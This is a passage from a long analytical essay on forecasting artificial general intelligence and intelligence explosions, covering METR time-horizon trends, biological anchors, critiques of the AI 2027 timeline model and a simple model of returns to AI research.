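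The second premise can fail. The United States spent about fifteen years and around a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. No law of physics ruled it out, but President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961 before any such aircraft had flown. AI developers have a stronger reason to continue. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantage of being first would drive people to build superintelligent machines. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind long-range AI predictions, Fisher and Severini (2025) accept that this pressure is immense but think it comes largely from the belief that AGI is inevitable. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors thought it was. On their view, whether the second premise holds is partly a matter of choice.

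The first premise supports AGI better than it supports an intelligence explosion. The brain shows that matter can be intelligent, but not that the return on AI research (Yudkowsky's *k*) would stay above 1 for long enough to cause an explosion. The nearest precedent in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is humanity's progress from agriculture to writing to science, which took some ten thousand years. That is quick by the standards of evolution but weak evidence for an explosion lasting months or years. Yudkowsky's 2011 claim about an explosion therefore needs more support than his 2021 argument for AGI provides.

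### Ice, atoms and fusion power

Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two examples from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody can say which numbers a lottery will draw, but a person who buys one ticket will almost certainly lose. An ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can follow its molecules. Adler, in a review of the book, explains easy calls as predictions about the state a system settles into, whatever path it takes.

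It is easy to predict whether the ice cube will melt completely because anyone can check whether there is enough heat. A 20-gram cube at freezing point needs about 6,700 joules to melt. A quarter of a litre of water at 40°C releases nearly 42,000 joules as it cools to freezing point, so the cube melts. If the water starts at 5°C in a sealed, insulated flask, only about 5,200 joules are available, so some of the ice remains. Nobody can do the same calculation for AGI because nobody knows how much research it requires.

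The ice cube example also doesn't show that "whether" is easier to answer than "when". People know from everyday experience that an ice cube will melt in minutes rather than years, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

A radioactive atom is a better example of an event that is certain to happen but has an unknown date. An atom of carbon-14 has a 50% chance of decaying within about 5,700 years, 75% within twice that time and 99.9% within ten times that time. No known measurement reveals whether a particular atom will decay tonight, but physicists can give the exact probability for any deadline because they have counted decays among vast numbers of identical atoms. Forecasters know less about AGI than physicists know about the atom, because they have only one history to look at and can't count how often civilisations like this one build AGI within fifty years.

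Fusion power resembles AI more closely. The Sun runs on fusion, the hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could set it off, and physicists have worked on reactors ever since. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades, but two decades later there was still no fusion power station. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, though the lasers had drawn roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released. All three premises held throughout those years, but nobody in 1955 could have worked out from them whether to expect a power station in 1975 or in 2075.

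The answer to whether fusion power will succeed depends on how the question is worded. It is safer to predict that a reactor will produce surplus electricity than that one will sell electricity for less than solar power. Even if physics allows the cheaper reactor, investors may never fund it. Similarly, for AI to be transformative, people have to adopt it as well as build it.

### A prediction without a deadline

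A forecast that AGI will arrive "eventually" can never be proven wrong, because if there is no AGI in 2100, it could still arrive later. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues note in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* that research on forecasting is effectively limited to events defined clearly enough for someone to establish whether they occurred. The "eventually" forecast could meet that standard only if AGI arrives.

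A defender can reply that a prediction may lose support without being refuted. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% probability that AGI is possible and, if it is, a 5% chance that it arrives in any given year. If fifty years pass without AGI, she should lower her probability that it is possible from 50% to about 7%.

The reply works only because she committed to a 5% chance each year. If she can lower that chance after every decade without transformative AI, she can go on believing that it will eventually arrive for as long as she likes. A forecast that it will arrive can be tested only if the forecaster also says something about the rate, as Yudkowsky did when he said that another century without it would shock him.

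### The dispute over track records

Forecasters who avoid near-term questions also give others little reason to trust them on distant ones. The pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022) made this complaint about Yudkowsky in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky mocked the forecasts on Metaculus but gave no probability distribution of his own that anyone could score.

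Yudkowsky answered that he had made a successful prediction. In April 2022, after the Metaculus date for an AI milestone moved about five years closer, he had publicly asked what the forecast would look like in three more years. He said the question implied that the date would move again, and a month later it moved about as far in the same direction. Eli Tyre, another reader, pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A third commenter thought the prediction was too easy to deserve credit, because such a volatile forecast was likely to move five years closer at some point in any three-year period. The date for general AI did swing widely afterwards, from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later to 2038.

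People in the thread also revisited Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how an intelligence explosion might happen. Hanson had expected AI to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, well before it could use ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. But Yudkowsky had imagined that a very small team might build an AI that quickly overtook the world, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that by 2022 the leading projects cost billions of dollars. Zack Davis, who raised the Cyc example, warned that with hindsight almost anyone can argue that what happened surprised them less than it surprised their opponents.

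Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for short-term questions on which they disagreed, and agreed on only one bet, about whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. The gold-medal results of July 2025 favour Yudkowsky's forecast, but only by two to one, or one bit of evidence. Christiano had expected the result to be "mostly noise".

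Defending Yudkowsky, adamShimi argued that there is too little evidence to give a precise date, but that a person can still know qualitative things about the future. Jotto999 replied that an uncertain forecaster should publish a wide distribution. Daniel Kokotajlo believed his own AGI forecasts were better than those on Metaculus, but conceded that nobody could check this for years and that outsiders might reasonably defer to Metaculus in the meantime.

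The missing record matters more for some of Yudkowsky's claims than for others. Readers can judge the argument from possibility and effort on its merits. But he and Soares also claim that they can tell easy predictions from hard ones, and readers have to take that on trust. Yudkowsky and Soares could demonstrate this skill if they labelled a few dozen short-range predictions "easy" in advance and nearly all of them came true.

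### Whether "whether" is settled

Critics dispute the predictions that Yudkowsky and Soares consider easy. According to a review in Lawfare, their book's thesis depends on three open questions, including how hard it is to give an AI the right goals and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

Fisher and Severini ask whether AGI would transform society, rather than whether anyone will build it, and conclude that the disagreement is more philosophical than technical. "Strong" believers, such as Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, hold that transformation is inevitable. In 1983 Vinge was more certain of the event than of the process behind it, which he said nobody could yet predict. "Weak" believers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call transformation likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Some sceptics dispute the believers' growth curves,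 while others reject long-range technological prediction altogether. According to Fisher and Severini, these groups disagree on three questions to which science can't prove an answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and be recognised by people, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

A machine that improves AI could start an intelligence explosion whether or not it understands anything. The question of whether intelligence requires biology therefore matters less here than is suggested by philosophers such as John Searle, who doubt that a machine could ever be truly intelligent.

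Part of the question about progress can be measured. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If so, a constant number of researchers would discover less and less, and an explosion would need research effort to grow fast enough to compensate. Such figures bear on the disagreement without settling it, so "philosophical" is too strong a word for it. Past curves can also mislead. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it later reached about 92%.

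Modis has also argued for years that Kurzweil mistakes the steep middle of an S-curve for endless exponential growth. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to flatten. If he is right, their apparent dispute about "whether" is about "when". The same could be true of an intelligence explosion, which happens only if AI becomes good enough at research to sustain the process before improvements become too hard to find. A forecaster who doesn't know how soon either will happen can't be sure which will come first, so she can't be sure whether there will be an explosion.

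### A small chance every year

In *What To Do*, a 2011 discussion of Baez's decision, one reader was convinced that "a small chance every year" could build up to near certainty. Another replied that this would follow if each year's chance were independent of the others.

With a fixed chance *p* each year, the probability that the event has happened within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% a year, that is 64% after 50 years, 87% after 100 and 98% after 200. The formula assumes that early failures are not evidence about later chances. If they are evidence that the task is harder than people thought, or impossible, the yearly chance falls. For example, if the chance is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second (if nothing has happened by then), 1/16 in the third, and so on, the overall probability never exceeds 50%, even though there is some chance every year. The overall probability approaches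 certainty only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit.

Anyone who believes AGI will eventually arrive must also assign probability to particular years, some of which may be close, but the belief alone doesn't determine which years. A forecaster who is 95% sure of AGI could spread that probability evenly over twenty years, at 4.75% a year, or over a thousand, at less than 0.1% a year. Her answer to "whether" sets only an upper limit on the probability for any date, since AGI by 2040, for example, can't be more likely than AGI at any time.

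For some decisions, it may be enough to know how likely an intelligence explosion is ever to happen. If a person thinks the probability is only 1%, no date could justify preparations that are worthwhile only above 5%. A high probability that it will happen eventually can support work that someone will have to do at some point. Yudkowsky took this position in 2011, saying that somebody had to work out how to make AI safe, that hardly anyone was trying, and that his choice of career did not depend on the date. In *Timescales Matter*, one reader agreed that the date should not dominate a choice between environmental work and work on AI, but still called the timescale one of the most important questions for deciding more broadly what to do with each moment.

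Baez asked "when" because he wanted to know whether AI would come in time to help with an ecological crisis he believed was already under way. He could not learn this from the answer "eventually", and he went on with his environmental project.

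## Extending a measured trend to an unknown threshold

A forecaster who wants a date, and not just "eventually", usually extends a trend. She needs to know how fast some measured quantity is changing, and at what level of that quantity the event would happen. That level is the threshold. If the quantity doubles at a steady pace, the wait is

time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

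Past measurements are evidence about the doubling time and the current level, but rarely about the threshold, because no AI system has crossed it yet.

Yudkowsky made this point with a joke in his 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. His "Moore's Law of Mad Science" holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if people knew the law was true, and so knew that the danger grows every year, they couldn't date the disaster without knowing the current minimum. If the cleverest person who wants to destroy the Earth has an IQ of 160, the minimum will reach that level in seven and a half years if it is now 165, but in sixty years if it is now 200.

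Moravec projected the growth of computing power well but misjudged how much human-level AI would need. In 1988 he projected that supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations a second by about 2010, which they did in 2008. He had also estimated, from what biologists knew about the retina, that the human brain does about the same amount of computation, and his mistaken date for human-level AI came from this estimate. Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the first. The second is much harder to quantify, and Yudkowsky thought people knew "almost nothing" about the third.

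### How METR measures a time horizon

Many current forecasts rely on the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at it. METR keeps a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length:

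P(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread (tdo, 2025), reports that METR first put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.8. The curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

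A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code would be quicker, so an eight-hour horizon is less than a day of that employee's work.

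The horizons of successive leading models lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means they have grown exponentially. In March 2025 METR also tried a linear function and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fit the data much worse. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown and because the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where it would level off.

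### Three doubling times from one series

METR originally found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and refitted the trend. Over the whole period, the doubling time was 196 days, which METR still rounds to seven months. From 2023 onwards, it was 131 days, or a little over four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months. From 2024 onwards, the doubling time was 89 days.

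The three rates differ mostly because their trend lines start at different dates. A forecaster who starts in 2024 assumes that something lasting changed around then, such as the arrival of "reasoning" models that work through a problem before they answer, and has fewer models to fit. The choice of tasks also affects the rate, which had been 109 days since 2024 on the old suite. The new suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed.

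Outsiders have tested how far the trend depends on METR's methods. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler had no data to check that.

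Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between about two minutes and 30 minutes of human time, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. This is a reason to distrust the 89-day figure in particular, because a trend line that starts in 2024 begins with easy doublings. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and o1, released that December, had one of about 40.

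But forecasters who used slower rates soon looked too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

### From sixteen hours to three years

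In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Suppose a forecaster starts from exactly 16 hours and expects an intelligence explosion to begin once AI can do much longer tasks. She might set the threshold at one working month (167 hours), one working year (2,000 hours) or three working years (6,000 hours).

One month: log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings
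One year: log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7.0 doublings
Three years: log₂(6,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 8.6 doublings

Multiplying by each doubling time and counting from May 2026 gives nine dates.

| Threshold | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 10 months (March 2027) | 14 months (June 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| One working year | 20 months (January 2028) | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
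| Three working years | 25 months (June 2028) | 34 months (March 2029) | 60 months (May 2031) |

The estimated wait ranges from ten months to five years. The choice of threshold changes it by a factor of 2.5 and the choice of doubling time by a factor of 2.4, so the two contribute about equally to the spread. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of seven months shortens the longest wait to about four years and seven months.

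The doubling time is easier to learn than the threshold. In one year, a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. With a good enough set of tasks, researchers could tell those rates apart well before most of the dates in the table. A year of measurements would not show whether the threshold is a one-month horizon or a three-year one, unless the explosion began in the meantime. The three thresholds are only examples, and METR's data don't rule out a threshold of thirty years, which is 3.3 doublings beyond three years.

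The table also uses the more generous 50% success rate. If the event requires 80% success, the starting point is lower. For GPT-5, the 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which adds about 2.5 doublings, or ten months at four months per doubling. The table also leaves out any further acceleration from AI's own contribution to research, which would make the event happen sooner. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this contribution is already large.

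### When the measure runs out

METR published the May figure with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as ones it completes, and by early 2026 few of its tasks were still too hard. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

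The margin of error is therefore wide, especially at the upper end. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was twelve times the lower one, compared with about four times for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. The limits for Opus 4.6 are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. That is about as long as the entire wait for month-long tasks shown in the table for that rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

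A question can therefore become harder to answer over time. It was easier to establish how fast time horizons were growing in mid-2025 than in spring 2026. In mid-2025, the best models' horizons were in the middle of the range the task suite could measure. By spring 2026, forecasters had more models to study, but the newest models' horizons were nearly too long for the suite to measure, so the evidence no longer distinguished between possible growth rates. As models improved, most AI benchmarks lost their usefulness in the same way. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) points out that nobody can forecast the scores of 2027 AI systems on a benchmark that doesn't exist yet.

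On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The results bear on whether AI can speed up AI research, but the second half of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

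New tasks can make the trend measurable again for a while, but it is impractical for METR to time people on very long tasks. Timing a 6,000-hour task properly would require somebody to work on it for three years, and by then the models METR wanted to test would be long out of date. For the thresholds that matter most, evaluators will have to rely on guesses about how long the work would take.

### Whether the threshold is on this scale at all

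METR measures time horizons on tidy tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI research includes a lot of work that is very different, so an AI could reach a time horizon of one working month on METR's tasks and still be unable to replace researchers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete its internal research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve of METR's form to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, in line with METR's rates but from a much lower level. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month after 6.2 more doublings, in about spring 2029.

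Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the company data more pessimistically. He says the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's trend imply. The curves just described support this, putting the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. This calculation is rough, because each curve rests on only two points and those lengths lie outside the range that OpenAI reported. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. Whether that counts as fast progress depends on which kind of success an intelligence explosion needs, and nobody has established that.

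METR's November update tested models' judgment directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies train models most easily on work that a computer can check, so the trend may be steepest for the skills that are easiest to measure. If choosing what to study is the bottleneck in AI research, the relevant threshold is on a different scale, with hardly any past data to extrapolate from.

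Other measures have the same difficulty. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that extending a steady line for another year or two often works. But forecasters still have to run the AI to find out which abilities go with which level of perplexity.

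In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity (the logarithm of this measure) of its base models, which gave people data to check the claim against. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the exchange in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from later training, which base-model perplexity doesn't measure. Knowing in 2023 that the threshold for research mathematics was about 0.76 would therefore have helped a forecaster little in predicting what models could do in 2025.

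### Biological anchors

Cotra made the best-known attempt to supply the missing threshold while working at Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. (TAI is transformative AI, in the same sense as here.) She took her candidates for the first answer from biology and measured them in FLOP, single steps of arithmetic:

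- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, that makes 10²⁴.
- The evolution anchor adds up the work of all the nervous systems in the history of life, which comes to about 10⁴¹.
- The genome anchor assumes that a model needs about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes of information. Training it would take about 10³³.
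- Three neural-network anchors start from a network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how long the network has to act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years, and run from about 10³⁰ to 10³⁶.

Cotra weighted the anchors, giving 65% to the three neural-network anchors together and 5% to the lifetime anchor. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and the most anyone would spend on training. She estimated a 50% probability that training would be affordable by around 2050.

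The lowest and highest anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, or about 56 doublings. If the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, doubles every year, using the highest anchor instead of the lowest delays the date by about 56 years. The median therefore depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra set by judgment.

Yudkowsky wrote his 2021 dialogue to attack this method. He argued that the brain's computation is a fact about how brains work, and that AI systems use computation differently. Neurons typically fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A computer can do a billion steps in sequence in that second, so someone who understood intelligence well could build a mind with far less computation than a brain uses, though someone who understood it badly might need far more. On this view, Cotra had repeated Moravec's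 mistake with better numbers, because she needed to estimate how much computation AI would require given what people will know at the time, and that can't be derived from biology.

Holden Karnofsky replied in December 2021 that the report was more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without a designer. If engineers can do at least as well, the evolution anchor is a rough upper limit on the computation needed, and projected computing power would make transformative AI more likely than not this century. Yudkowsky's objection barely weakens this argument, since clever design would bring the date forward.

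Scott Alexander gave a more grudging defence in 2022. He noted that machines often perform within a few powers of ten of their natural counterparts, so the brain's figure should be at least slightly informative about AI. This is a reasonable defence of a wide range. But the upper limit is less certain than it looks, because Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environments in which animals evolved, and because evolution may have been lucky on Earth.

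Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Her model can be rerun with the new rate, but no comparable measurement exists for the weights on the anchors. Cotra had already moved her median earlier, to about 2040, in 2022.

### The automated-coder requirement

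The AI Futures Project sets its threshold on METR's time-horizon scale. Its current model, published at the end of 2025, projects computing power and research effort, converts them into a time horizon, and predicts that the automated coder will arrive when the horizon at 80% success reaches a required length. A cautious forecaster has reason to set that length high, because an AI that could replace a company's programmers would have to handle large projects that are messier than METR's tasks.

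Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut the task length he required from three years to one. A threefold cut is 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this alone brings the date forward by about six months. No AI had come near either length, so no measurement could show which was right. Kokotajlo may have had good reasons from watching the newest coding agents, but the threshold was still an expert's guess.

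The group has also had to defend the shape of its curve. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal examined the forecast that came with *AI 2027*. Its version of the trend gave a large share of the probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, then *n* doublings take

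4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 40 months, however large *n* becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite within that time. Starting from 16 hours, this curve reaches three-year tasks in 24 months, compared with 34 months under steady doubling.

titotal objected that the starting point hardly matters on such a curve. An AI that could manage only one-second tasks would reach three-year tasks in 37 months, just 13 months after the AI that starts at 16 hours. With steady doubling it would be more than five years behind. A model that gives similar dates for such different systems, titotal argued, gets its answer mainly from the assumed shape, and the authors had neither fitted that shape to the historical data nor justified it well. titotal also found that a curve the group had published to illustrate the forecast was not one that the model produced.

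Eli Lifland, who had led the work on the forecast, conceded and corrected several errors but defended the shape of its curve. His main argument was that an AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. He also thought moving from one-year to two-year projects probably takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day projects. The current model still allows later doublings to need less progress than earlier ones.

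Lifland's argument gives a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point. It doesn't show that the bend has begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 3%. METR's comparison in March 2025 favoured steady doubling. The faster growth since 2024 fits a bending curve and a single jump to a faster steady rate equally well. To tell these apart, forecasters need reliable measurements of horizons well above 16 hours. METR's suite could not provide them in May 2026, but its longer tasks might.

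## Why small changes in assumptions move the date of an intelligence explosion

A forecaster who knew the threshold would know when an intelligence explosion could start, but not how long the feedback would take once AI systems can do the research. If they can do it in 2029, AI far beyond today's would arrive in 2031 if the feedback takes two years and in 2079 if it takes fifty, though few people would call the slower case an explosion.

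The duration can vary this much because two opposing effects are nearly balanced. AI researchers get better, which speeds up progress, but further improvements get harder to find, which slows it down. If one effect is even slightly stronger, the difference compounds over many rounds of improvement and becomes large.

### A model with two numbers

Let *A* be the level of AI, scaled so that *A* = 1 when AI systems take over AI research. Suppose that *A* is growing at a rate *g* at that point, and that its growth rate then changes in proportion to *A*^*e*. The exponent *e* is positive if increases in *A* speed up research by more than they make further progress harder. For example, if doubling *A* doubles the speed of research but makes each further percentage gain 1.5 times as hard, growth speeds up by a third with every doubling, and *e* is about 0.4. If difficulty also doubles, *e* is zero,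 and if it more than doubles, *e* is negative.

The growth rate is the change in *A* divided by *A*, so the change itself is

d*A*/d*t* = *g* × *A*^(1 + *e*)

To find how long *A* takes to reach a given level, put *A* on one side and time on the other:

d*A* ÷ *A*^(1 + *e*) = *g* × d*t*

Adding up both sides, from *A* = 1 at time zero to level *A* at time *t*, gives

(1 − *A*^(−*e*)) ÷ *e* = *g* × *t*

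and therefore

*t* = (1 − *A*^(−*e*)) ÷ (*g* × *e*)

If *e* is above zero, *A*^(−*e*) approaches zero as *A* grows, so *t* never exceeds 1 ÷ (*g* × *e*). The model diverges at that time, meaning that *A* passes every finite level before then. If *e* is zero, *A* grows exponentially and never diverges. If *e* is below zero, *A* still grows, but its percentage growth rate falls over time.

If *g* is 1 per year, AI at first doubles about every eight months. The model then diverges after 2 years if *e* is 0.5, after 10 years if *e* is 0.1, and after 50 years if *e* is 0.02. If *e* is −0.02, it never diverges. The curve that titotal criticised, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, has the same form, with an *e* of about 0.15.

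### Averages that do not exist

Nobody knows *e*, so a forecaster might give it a probability distribution, such as a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Her median time to divergence is then 5 years, and her 10th percentile is about 1.4 years. She has no finite 90th percentile, because in about 31% of cases *e* is zero or less and the model never diverges.

Her forecast has no finite mean either. The mean is infinite even if she leaves out the cases that never diverge, because values of *e* just above zero give such long times. A simulation would still print an average, but the figure would depend on how close to zero its random draws came.

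These numbers are only illustrative, and small changes to them change the result a lot. The following table varies the mean of *e* and holds the standard deviation at 0.4.

| Mean of *e* | 10th percentile | Median | Chance of divergence within two years | Chance of no divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 years | 5 years | 23% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 years | 10 years | 16% | 40% |
| 0 | 2.0 years | None | 11% | 50% |

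The median goes from five years to having no value, while the 10th percentile moves by about seven months. Two forecasters who disagree slightly about *e* can therefore publish very different medians and still nearly agree about the chance of a very fast explosion. Someone deciding whether to prepare for one needs only that chance, which is less sensitive to *e*.

Real growth also meets limits, and no real *A* becomes infinite. A more realistic target is a thousandfold rise.

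| *e* | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 0.1 | 5.0 years | 10 years |
| 0.02 | 6.5 years | 50 years |
| 0 | 6.9 years | Never |
| −0.1 | 10 years | Never |
| −0.5 | 61 years | Never |

When *e* is near zero, much of the date's sensitivity to it comes from asking when the model reaches infinity. Lowering *e* from 0.1 to 0.02 delays divergence by forty years, but delays the thousandfold rise by only a year and a half. A forecaster can make her question easier to answer by asking when the model reaches a chosen finite level. She still has to estimate *e* to within a few tenths, and she also needs *g*, since halving *g* doubles every time listed in both tables.

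### Estimates of returns to research

Most attempts to estimate something like *e* start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which researchers produce new ideas at a rate proportional to

*L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many people rarely get twice as much done. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is positive, growth slows.

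Automation changes this because the number of AI researchers grows as AI becomes more efficient. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, models this number as the available computing power times *A*, the efficiency with which AI uses computing power. Substituting this for *L* and holding computing power constant gives *A*^(1 + λ − β), so *e* is λ − β. The model includes growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. The paper suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

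Economists usually report the ratio λ ÷ β, which is above 1 exactly when *e* is above zero. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated this ratio for several kinds of software and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. A 2025 model by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. If β is 0.5, ratios of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4 correspond to an *e* of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. If *g* is 1, the feedback never diverges at a ratio of 0.8, but it diverges in ten years at 1.2 and in five years at 1.4.

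Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated the same ratio for AI research as a whole. When algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow at constant rates, the ratio equals the first growth rate divided by the second. They assumed that efficiency triples every year, so that a given capability needs a third of the computing power it did a year before. Research effort, measured by staff and chips at the leading companies, had also grown about threefold a year, which puts the ratio at about 1, on the boundary.

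Other published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. One, covering improvements in every stage of training, is tenfold a year, which would make the ratio 2.1. Another, for the initial training of the largest models, is 2.5-fold a year, which would make the ratio 0.8. The evidence is therefore compatible with returns to research either above or below the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

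### The loop with people still in it

AI systems do not yet do all the research at any company, so better AI raises research effort by less than the fully automated model assumes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating if staff and computing power stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

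- the ratio just described, which they put at 1;
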